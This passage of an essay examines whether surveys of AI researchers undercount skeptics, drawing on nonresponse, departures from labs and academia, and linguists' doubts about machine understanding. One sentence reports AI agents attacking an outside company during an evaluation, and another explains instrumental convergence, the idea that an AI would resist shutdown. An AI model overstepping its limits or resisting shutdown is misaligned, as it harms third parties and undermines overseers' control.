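The median would drop below 5% if about one in six non-respondents had refused for that reason. Two out of twelve is also one in six, which is uncomfortable for AI Impacts, but twelve people out of many thousands are too few to support much of a conclusion, and people with a grievance were probably the most likely to click on the link. Even at one in six, almost half of all authors would still give a chance of 5% or more. Refusals could therefore have made authors look somewhat more worried than they are,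 but they are unlikely to have hidden a field that mostly dismisses the risk.

### Frontier labs and safety leaders

The survey of authors probably misses believers as well. Portfolio reports that the 2024 wave likely underrepresents frontier lab researchers, because their companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts takes its list from. These researchers are absent because of their employers' policies, but they may well be less doubtful than the authors who remain.

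*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth through recursive self-improvement. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews are some evidence that the two groups differ, but they can't establish what share of each group is skeptical, because the interviewers spoke to few people and picked them for their prominence.

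Doubters are rarest among the people who lead AI safety work. A survey in February 2026, around the time of the Summit on Existential Security, covered leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Each gave the year by which they thought AGI would more likely than not exist. The middle half of the answers ran from about 2032 to 2037. The authors surveyed in 2023 instead estimated when full automation would arrive, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to some year after 2120.

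The write-up acknowledged that a group of safety leaders selects for high concern about AI. The commenter titotal replied that such a group also selects for short timelines, though less strongly, because AI safety seems less pressing to people who think AGI is very far away. Titotal added that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI and doubt that AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

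Titotal is surely right about the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, because more than two years of rapid progress separate the two surveys, and the safety leaders were forecasting a less demanding milestone than machines that do everything. Field's survey avoids both problems, since everyone rated the same statements. The safety researchers he surveyed disagreed much more strongly than the academics with the claim that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. So the groups do differ, although some of the difference may come from what safety researchers learned on the job.

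Leaders whose median dates are close together can still each think they might be wrong by a century. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting very fast progress, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. A reader who sees only the medians will probably think the question is more settled than the respondents do.

### Whether doubters know the arguments

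Doubters may also be people who haven't heard the case for worrying. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI system achieve many different goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none once somebody switched it off.

Field found that his respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that its users can control and those who see it as an agent that could escape control. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

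One interpretation is that the doubters think of AI as a tool because nobody has shown them why a capable system might resist its users, and that they would worry more if somebody did. If so, a poll that gave their views full weight would partly measure unfamiliarity with the subject.

It could equally be that only worried people study the concepts. The term "instrumental convergence" comes from writing about AI risk, and a computer vision researcher who finds that literature implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Similarly, believers can probably name more arguments for God's existence than atheists can, but that doesn't prove that atheism comes from ignorance. LeCun's argument about evolved desires shows that someone can know about instrumental convergence and reject it.

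Some of Field's results are a reason not to make too much of the term "instrumental convergence" on either reading. More than three-quarters of his respondents agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 79% had never heard of the term. At least 56% must therefore have agreed without having heard of it, so most of the concern in his sample evidently came from something other than knowing the term.

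The survey of authors supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts says that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates that were similar to other people's or somewhat higher. The difference would probably be bigger if studying the subject turned doubters into believers, or if only believers studied it. But someone can think about AI for years without reading the arguments, including this one.

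Authors seem to doubt the argument's conclusion, whether or not they know the argument by name. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. The median author rated only one trait, "take actions to attain power", as less likely than not.

Researchers could test the two explanations by picking AI authors at random, paying half of them to read the best case for instrumental convergence and the best replies to it, and then comparing how worried the two halves are. If the readers became much more worried, the doubters had lacked information. Otherwise, people who were already worried had probably sought out the concepts.

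Surveying people who already want to hear about AI risk wouldn't work nearly as well, because they include few doubters to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the authors surveyed in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of that difference, although the Harvard survey also worded the question differently, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later.

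### What signed statements can show

An open letter gives even less information about doubters than a survey with a poor response rate. Readers of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, can count its signatories but can't tell how many other people saw it and disagreed. Those who didn't sign include opponents, people who never heard of the letter, people who feared annoying an employer, and people who supported most of it but disliked a sentence. A survey at least has a list of the people invited, so readers know how many didn't answer.

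The 2024 survey of authors shows how a count of signatures could mislead. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34% said the same of faster progress. If nonrespondents were split the same way, each side would have nearly 7,000 supporters among the people invited. Either side could publish a letter with thousands of expert signatures, and someone who saw only that letter might reasonably think the experts agreed.

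People worried about AI risk write most of the arguments about it, and they probably organize most of the open letters too. Signed statements could therefore come overwhelmingly from them even if doubters outnumbered them.

Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, featuring twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade says its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

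Statements like these are still useful. A dozen named employees are enough to disprove the claim that nobody who builds AI is worried about it, and their reasons may be good whatever their colleagues think. Readers can also check what a signatory has worked on and who pays them, which they can't do with an anonymous survey. But estimating how many people disagree requires a list of those who had the chance to sign. To provide one, the organizers of a letter could write to everybody in a defined group, such as all those with a paper at one conference, and publish how many refused and how many never replied.

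## Researchers who left AI, fell silent or changed their minds

A survey sent to every author at a conference would still miss people who have stopped publishing there. Some of them presumably stopped because they no longer believed in the work. Other doubters stay in the field but say nothing, and some adopt the majority's opinion. All three make doubt look rarer, but it actually becomes rarer only when doubters change their minds.

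Consider again the field with 90 people who expect AGI within 20 years and 35 who doubt it. If everyone answered a survey, it would find that 72% expect AGI by then. If ten doubters left the field, or stayed but didn't reply, the next survey would find 78%. If the ten changed their minds instead, it would find 80%. The 80% would be accurate, but the 78% would overstate the share of the original 125 people who expect AGI within 20 years, which would still be 72% because none of them had changed their mind.

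A pollster couldn't tell from the results whether a doubter had left AI, fallen silent or changed their mind. Finding out requires asking them, and a few well-known doubters have explained themselves at length.

### Two researchers who left

Between 1968 and 1970, at MIT, Terry Winograd built SHRDLU, one of the most admired programs of early AI. It held a typed conversation in English about colored blocks on a simulated tabletop and moved them on request. Winograd later left AI for human-computer interaction, the study of how to design computers that people can use easily. Vendelø (2002) asked him why he left in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*.

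Winograd gave several reasons. He had wanted both to model human language and to make computers easier to use, and he came to see that these were separate goals. He also rejected the view of Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI lab, that human intelligence is similar in nature to the programs AI researchers write. In an earlier statement quoted by Vendelø, Winograd said his conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had influenced his "complete shift of research direction". *Terry Winograd ’66*, a profile by Colorado College, where he took his first degree, reports that he decided as a matter of principle that computers should work better with people and that replacing people was the wrong goal.

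Disbelief was therefore one of several motives, and even Winograd might struggle to say how much it mattered. He had helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed the nuclear arms race, but he told Vendelø that this had nothing to do with his leaving AI.

For about five years between the two fields, he "had no label" for his work, which was mostly philosophical writing with Fernando Flores, a former member of Salvador Allende's government in Chile. He settled on human-computer interaction partly because graduate students in a computer science department couldn't build careers on philosophical reflection. During those five years, a pollster could have listed him as an AI researcher, a philosopher or neither.

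When Vendelø interviewed him in 2000, Winograd nearly fit the definition of a missing skeptic. He had been an AI expert, had left the field partly because of doubts about it, and was still doubtful. He said that AI "will happen" but was much further away than many of its proponents thought, because the basic science was missing and would have to come from biology. He might not have counted as a timeline skeptic, though, because he guessed that the science would take "another 10, 20 or 50 years", which falls on both sides of the two-decade line. The interview is also too old to establish what he thinks now.

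He entered AI because it combined his interests in language and computers, and he says he had no philosophical commitment to it. This doesn't fit the usual account of selection, in which optimists join the field and pessimists stay away. If many people enter for reasons like his, most of the sorting by belief may happen later, when they decide whether to stay.

Philip Agre earned a doctorate at MIT's AI lab in 1988 and became a social scientist who studied computing. In an autobiographical essay published in 1997, he traces his doubts to a notebook in which he recorded small daily events, such as silverware slipping into the garbage disposal. AI researchers at the time assumed that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. Agre came to think that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings, and that AI had started from the wrong picture of the mind.

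He tried to prove this by building programs. One stacked simulated blocks by reasoning afresh at each moment, without a finished plan. His fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, wrote Pengi, which played a video game in a similar way. Agre later decided that both programs still contained some of the confusions they were meant to avoid. For example, they had an overhead view of their simulated worlds, which made it too easy to keep track of everything.

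Colleagues told Agre that if his alternative was so good, he should write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He thought this demand was unfair because AI researchers used words like "plan" so loosely that they could say any successful program had a plan, so a critic who built something new would be told that it used existing ideas. Agre also often encountered an explicit rule against criticizing other people's work, on the grounds that the only proper argument was a system that performed better.

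Agre pointed out that if every paper has to present a working system, many good criticisms will go unpublished. Surveys of published authors would then miss researchers who had only criticisms to offer, even if they kept their jobs. The problem is probably smaller today, since AI conferences accept papers that only test or criticize existing systems.

Agre spent several years trying to reform the field through what he called a "critical technical practice", in which people who build AI would also examine the assumptions behind it. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes this as treating AI partly as mathematized philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different. Although his criticisms were severe, Agre said he left because he felt he had said everything he had to say "through the medium of computer programs".

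His account gives no sign that he was forced out of AI. MIT gave students wide freedom, and a foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate school. Other researchers were developing similar ideas about improvised action, and their approach had become respectable in AI by the time he wrote the essay, so people who shared his doubt could evidently stay in the field.

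It is also doubtful that he was a timeline skeptic. The essay gives no date for human-level AI, and he thought AI could contribute a great deal to our understanding of human life if its researchers became more reflective. Like many of the academics in Field's survey, he objected to a method.

### Converts who stay and converts who go

Winograd and Agre both worked in AI before losing confidence in its main approach, unlike people who never entered the field because the whole project seemed silly. Their cases point to another way surveys can go wrong.

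Researchers who stop believing in AI have more reason to leave the field than those who come to believe in it. Suppose that in the field of 125, ten doubters become believers and stay, while ten believers become doubters and leave. Of the original 125, 90 still expect AGI, the same number as before. But the field now has 90 believers and 25 doubters, so a survey would find that 78% expect AGI. If respondents were also asked whether they had changed their minds, ten would report becoming believers and none would report becoming doubters. A reader would naturally conclude that all the arguments favored expecting AGI.

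The best-known recent converts became more convinced that AI would arrive soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, a skeptic for decades, also changed his mind. They may have been right to do so, because language models had improved far more than most people expected. But we can't infer from famous converts how many people went the other way, because researchers who quietly lose interest in AI seldom make the news.

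### Weizenbaum and Dreyfus

Joseph Weizenbaum kept his post but became a critic of AI. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. He was alarmed that a simple program could have this effect. He was more upset when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and others proposed using such programs for real therapy, an idea he called "obscene".

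Weizenbaum said his real break with the field came over that proposal. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argues that computers should not do certain tasks, whether or not they can. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum also objected to MIT's military research, which he linked to the bombing of villages in Vietnam.

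Most of this has little to do with whether AI would work. A machine that did therapy perfectly would still have offended Weizenbaum, and McCarthy replied directly to that objection. But Weizenbaum also had technical doubts. IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* says he accused colleagues of overselling AI and of failing to meet their goals in a reasonable time. MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85* adds that he thought it wrong and dangerous to assume that computers could do anything given enough processing power. A survey might have recorded him as a skeptic about when AI would arrive but an alarmist about its harms.

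Weizenbaum called himself a heretic, but he had tenure, which MIT gave him within four years of his arrival in 1963. He stayed until he retired in 1988, 12 years after publishing *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A survey of MIT's computer scientists would have included him throughout, but a survey of people publishing new AI systems might well not have. Graduate students had no such protection. The critics we know about may therefore make disagreement look safer than it was, since students who left early were usually too little known for historians to write about.

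Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, never worked in AI. He switched from physics to philosophy at Harvard, spent short periods at Brandeis and MIT, and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 (Times Higher Education, *Hubert Dreyfus, 1929-2017*, 2017). In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI to alchemy. He argued that human skill depends on an informal sense of the situation that nobody could write down as rules. For example, an experienced driver doesn't consult a list of instructions before braking.

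Dreyfus was probably the field's most famous skeptic, but his skepticism isn't why he worked outside it. He would have been in a philosophy department even if he had admired the AI labs' work. Adding him to a survey of AI experts would change the definition of an expert, which may be a good idea but doesn't correct for selection.

People disagreed at the time about whether philosophers belong in such a survey. In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT's AI lab argues that the philosophers Dreyfus relied on "simply cannot be relevant" to whether a mechanical arm can catch a ball. Engineers can work that out from the arm's speed and precision. Papert is right about the arm, but his argument is weaker on whether a program understands what it is told. Winograd and Agre, who could both build AI programs, thought Dreyfus had something to teach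 them.

Dreyfus may have reduced the number of doubters inside AI. He helped persuade Winograd to change direction, and he was one of the critics who led Agre to read the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Both men eventually left the field. When an outside critic convinces insiders and they then leave, the field can look more united than before.

### Doubters and worriers who keep quiet

Dreyfus recalled that while he taught at MIT, colleagues who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Weizenbaum thought Dreyfus was wrong about many things, but made a point of eating with him because he considered the others' behavior childish. If people avoided Dreyfus, anyone in the lab who partly agreed with him had a good reason not to say so. We can't know now how many such people there were, and there may have been few.

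An anonymous survey partly solves this problem, since people can admit to an opinion they would hide from a colleague. The problem remains in published arguments, interviews and signed letters, which all require a name.

We have better evidence of silence among people who worry about AI than among people who doubt it. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If that is true, public statements understate the worry inside the labs.

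The claim rests on Coxon's own conversations, and the response to it only partly supports it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports support from Samuel Marks, another team leader there. Both confirm that the fear is real, but they did so under their own names while still employed, so Anthropic can't be suppressing such views very effectively.

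Employees also have a financial reason to keep quiet. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He said this meant he had nothing to gain from boosting the company's valuation. Colleagues with several years of shares have more to lose by speaking out. This should deter researchers who think the models are about to stall at least as much as those who think they are dangerous, because investors would probably be more alarmed to hear that the models are about to stall.

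### Leaving a company without leaving AI

Many researchers who leave a company keep working on AI. The clearest case is LeCun, who left Meta to work on world models, his alternative to large language models, at AMI Labs. A poll of Meta's researchers would no longer include this prominent doubter, but a survey of published AI authors still would, provided he keeps publishing and answers it.

If people who distrust language models tend to leave the companies that bet on them, the remaining staff will be more confident in the method than AI researchers as a whole. A poll of a company's employees doesn't measure the opinion of the field, and readers would be mistaken to treat the views of people who chose to build a technology as a neutral estimate of whether it will work.

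University researchers can leave a topic in a similar way. In *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, who study AI in games, offer "survival strategies for depressed AI academics" who can't match the computing power of large companies. A professor in that position might move to smaller models, or to a problem the companies ignore.

Such a move needn't involve doubt. The professor may have given up on large models because she is convinced that scale works and knows she can't afford it, so large-model research would have lost a believer. She is still an AI researcher, so a survey of conference authors would still reach her. Togelius and Yannakakis based their strategies on their own experience and on discussions at academic and industry venues they attend. Their guide is evidence that some academics feel squeezed out, but it can't show how many changed topic or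 what they believed.

Worried researchers leave companies too. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Coxon told Axios, according to Mint, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what it would do as the pressure to win increased. (Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over a paper critical of language models, doesn't fit either group neatly, because her main concern was harm that AI was already doing.)

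Each such departure makes a company's staff slightly less worried on average, but a large change takes many departures. At a company where 400 of 1,000 researchers were seriously worried, 143 of the 400 would have to resign before the worried share fell from 40% to 30%. A few famous resignations can't have had an effect that large. Many worried people also stay, as Hubinger and Marks have, often because they think they can do more good inside.

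Departures like LeCun's from Meta and Coxon's push a company's average opinion in opposite directions. LeCun thought the danger was low and had a low opinion of language models, while Coxon expected self-improving superintelligence soon and feared it. Together, such departures could leave the average roughly unchanged but make researchers appear to agree more than they do. In a lab of 100 researchers, for example, ten might think the lab's models are a dead end, ten might think the models will probably cause a catastrophe, and 80 might think neither. If both groups of ten quit, the average forecast might hardly move, but a poll of the lab would no longer include anyone at either extreme.

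### How to find out why people leave

These careers show that doubt can push people out of AI, but not how often. We know about Winograd and Agre because they were unusually good at AI and unusually willing to explain why they left.

Counting departures wouldn't show how many people left because they had become skeptical of AI. A student who quits a doctoral program because she can't get computing time looks the same in a university's records as one who has decided that the field is a bubble. An employer's records will show that somebody resigned, but not whether he left the field or took a better-paid AI job. Asking people for their main reason would help, but the answers could still mislead because the reasons affect each other. People may burn out faster on work they have stopped believing in, and will put up with low pay for longer if they think they are close to something important.

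A better study would ask people what they believe before they have any reason to leave. Researchers could survey everyone who starts an AI doctorate at a group of universities in one year, asking when they expect AGI and whether they trust current methods, and repeat the questions annually. They would keep surveying people who left, and would pay them to reply, since former students have little other reason to. If doubters left more often than believers with similar pay, supervisors and access to computing, doubt would be the most likely explanation. The annual questions would also identify people like Agre, who started without doubts and developed them while working in the field.

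The study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of believers and 15% of doubters left, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study would also have to run for a long time, because someone like Winograd can spend five years between fields.

AI Impacts might be able to do a quicker and cheaper study using the forecasts it already has from its 2023 survey. If it can still match answers to names, it could check whether respondents who gave late dates for human-level AI are more likely to have stopped publishing since then than those who gave early dates. It could then ask those who stopped what they are doing now, which would separate people who left AI from people who joined a company that doesn't let them publish.

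## Cognitive science and linguistics: doubts about whether machines understand

Language models don't depend on hand-written rules, so Dreyfus's objection to early AI doesn't directly apply to them, but linguists and cognitive scientists have raised other objections. Some argue that text alone can't teach a machine what words mean. Others argue that no machine could learn to behave like a person in a realistic amount of time.

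Doubts about machine understanding matter to AGI forecasts only if a machine without understanding would fail at some of the work people do. The main arguments differ widely on whether it would.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

The best-known argument comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and an intent it can evoke. The intent is what a speaker wants to communicate about something outside language. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it.

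Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that learns only to predict text. They describe meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with what a speaker intends by it, and a language model is trained only on the expressions. They conclude that it can't learn how expressions relate to intentions, and that more text wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

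They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help her.

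Another of Bender and Koller's examples uses the programming language Java. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller acknowledge that this test is unfair. They argue that a system that knew what Java code meant could run it, but that the training data left out what the model would need to know.

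Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, so the text contains some of the information this example treats as missing. Bender and Koller accept this, but they say a developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret the tests. That seems doubtful, because a model that has to predict the number after "the output should be" will do better if it can work out the output, even if nobody has told it what a test is. Ordinary writing contains similar material, such as recipes that describe what happens if the oven is too hot and textbooks with answers at the back.

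The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the question is partly empirical, because how much anyone can infer from patterns in data depends on what the universe is like. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he mentions his earlier reply to Bender and Koller, which used the history of physics as evidence on whether a machine could learn to predict physical processes. If he is right, an argument from definitions can't settle the question.

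Bender and Koller also used the octopus story to predict that a system trained on form will fail once a conversation takes an unfamiliar turn. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an OpenAI model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But in June 2020, a month before they presented their paper, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Christopher Potts, chair of linguistics at Stanford, gave it logic questions to show his group that it had only memorized things. He told Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, that after several attempts he had to admit it was "much more than a party trick".

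Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can reply that GPT-3 didn't understand the logic questions even when it answered them well. But then good answers don't require understanding. Bender and Koller had already written that if models trained only on text came to translate as accurately as other systems, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same might be true of programming or legal research. A person could then accept everything they say about meaning and still expect AGI in five years, because AGI is defined here by what machines can do.

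Bender and Koller also accept that a machine might learn meaning from text combined with photographs, or from data on how people respond to what is said to them. Many current models learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so they fall at least partly outside the argument. Bender and Koller also think large language models may become important parts of a system that does understand. The paper gives no reason to count them as timeline skeptics.

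### A proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, which means that the time and data required grow too fast with the size of the problem, n, for anyone to finish. When n is 100, for instance, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. They are clearly timeline skeptics, since they think it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind.

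Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has perfect data on how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her goal is modest. She needs a reasonable chance of finding a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. n is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but only slowly. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a program that chose at random would look human 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than that.

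The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved this puzzle intractable.

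Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run her method on them, and test the resulting program on new examples. After enough repetitions, she would know whether her best program beat chance. If it did, some short program must predict the labels perfectly, and if it didn't, none could. She would have a fast solution to a puzzle that has none, so she can't have a fast learning method. (This relies on the standard assumption in computer science that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.)

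Guerzhoy objects that the puzzle and the engineering task use different data. Examples in the puzzle can come from almost any process that a computer can run efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia's data come from people. A method might learn human behavior quickly and still fail on the puzzle. The proof's appendix requires a method that works on any data of the permitted kind, so the theorem shows only that no fast method works on all such data, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show whether a fast method can learn human behavior.

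He also shows that the proof would rule out things machines already do. Every step still works if one replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The same steps would even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to show that human behavior is one of the cases that machines can't learn quickly. One such case is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the result. But human behavior is full of regularities. For example, when people play chess, their moves follow the rules.

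A defender of the proof could answer that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning the procedure may be much easier if the data include the steps people write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, a machine will certainly fail, but we won't learn much about AI from its failure.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claimed proof. It doesn't show that machines can learn human-like behavior, and he says so. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, which is a fair reply to companies that talk as though it were. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by some date isn't claiming it is inevitable.

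Even if someone repaired the proof, it would have limited bearing on AGI. A program scores well on the formula by doing what people do, while AGI as defined here only has to do the work at least as well as people. A chess program that finds moves no person would consider could score badly on the formula and still win every game.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI to look human only in undemanding tests. They write that anyone who finds a system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. They may be right about many tests, but unless they say in advance which test would be critical enough, they can dismiss any result that contradicts their prediction.

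### Marcus on unreliable generalization

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, makes the more testable claim that systems which learn statistical patterns do well on problems resembling their training data but generalize unreliably to others. In 2018 he told the New York Times that language systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose", a remark that Bender and Koller praise for its care.

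They also describe two experiments from 2019 that support him. Both tested BERT, a Google language model that had broken many records. In one, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned to rely on shortcuts such as shared words, which often work. But "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. When researchers built a test on which the shortcuts failed, BERT did significantly worse than chance. In the other experiment, BERT's impressive score on a test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance once researchers added examples that negated part of the originals.

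Later models had similar gaps. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about a paper from late 2023 in which the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers.

These results show that a model can score well using a poor method, but they can't show that better models will have the same weakness. BERT is very old by AI standards. Developers can also fix a particular failure once it is published, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has become more reliable in general or has just learned the published cases.

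The events of 2026 provide evidence both for and against Marcus. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. The attack was a long task, and a system able to handle only familiar examples would probably have failed at it. But the attack also showed that the agents weren't reliable in any ordinary sense.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think people resist this conclusion because of confusion about the term and a bias in favor of human minds.

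Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that much of their case depends on benchmarks, which test particular abilities in controlled conditions. A system can do well on them without being generally intelligent. This seems right, and also matters to anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do, because benchmarks are rarely much like jobs.

Marcus also objects to definitions that equate AGI with doing a large share of economically useful work. A machine could do most people's jobs and still not be AGI as he uses the term. If a survey asked him and Chen when AGI will arrive but didn't define it, their answers might be decades apart even if they agreed about everything current models can do.

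Part of Marcus's claim can be tested without defining "understanding." If learning from statistical patterns is inherently unreliable, models should continue to do much worse on new kinds of problems than on familiar ones, even as their scores on both improve. If that gap closes, the claim will be hard to defend.

### Linguists and cognitive scientists who disagree

The Nature comment is itself evidence that these fields are divided. Erika Johnson reports for UC San Diego that the comment's four authors, all faculty there, discussed the question extensively for a year. Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks work in philosophy, and Mikhail Belkin works on AI and data science.

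Within linguistics, the sharpest dispute is over Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with much of the structure of grammar, since children hear too little language to work it out. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learned grammar from text without built-in rules. Chomsky's supporters can reply that the models train on far more language than a child will ever hear, so their success doesn't show that a child could learn the same way.

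The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a position between the two, that language models can't replace linguistic theory but are useful evidence about what can be learned from examples. Chomsky had claimed that the models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, in which case they could reveal little about why human languages are the way they are. In 2024 Futrell and Mahowald helped Julie Kallini, a doctoral student at Stanford, test this claim. The team trained small models on artificial versions of English, some with the words shuffled, and the models learned the least natural versions less easily than ordinary English.

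This dispute is only loosely connected to AGI. A linguist could agree with Piantadosi about grammar and still think that language models will never run a company. A researcher can also doubt the models' design and be impressed by their abilities. Raymond Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, isn't "conceptually the right model" for processing language. But he also said he hadn't realized such a model could do amazing things with enough data.

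Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind concerned AGI more directly. He had spent decades studying how people make analogies, and he thought machines were very far from doing anything similar. In 2023 he said that language models had undermined this belief, and that the prospect of AI overtaking people frightened him. He knew the subject unusually well, so his change of mind is better evidence than that of someone who had never thought about the question. It also shows that people who have spent their careers in cognitive science can be swayed by evidence from AI.

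### What language researchers believed in 2022

The views of prominent people can show that a field is divided, but not how evenly. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. Respondents had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years. This is the same survey in which most respondents doubted that AI could cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe.

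About 6,300 people qualified for the survey, and 327 completed it. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
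| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

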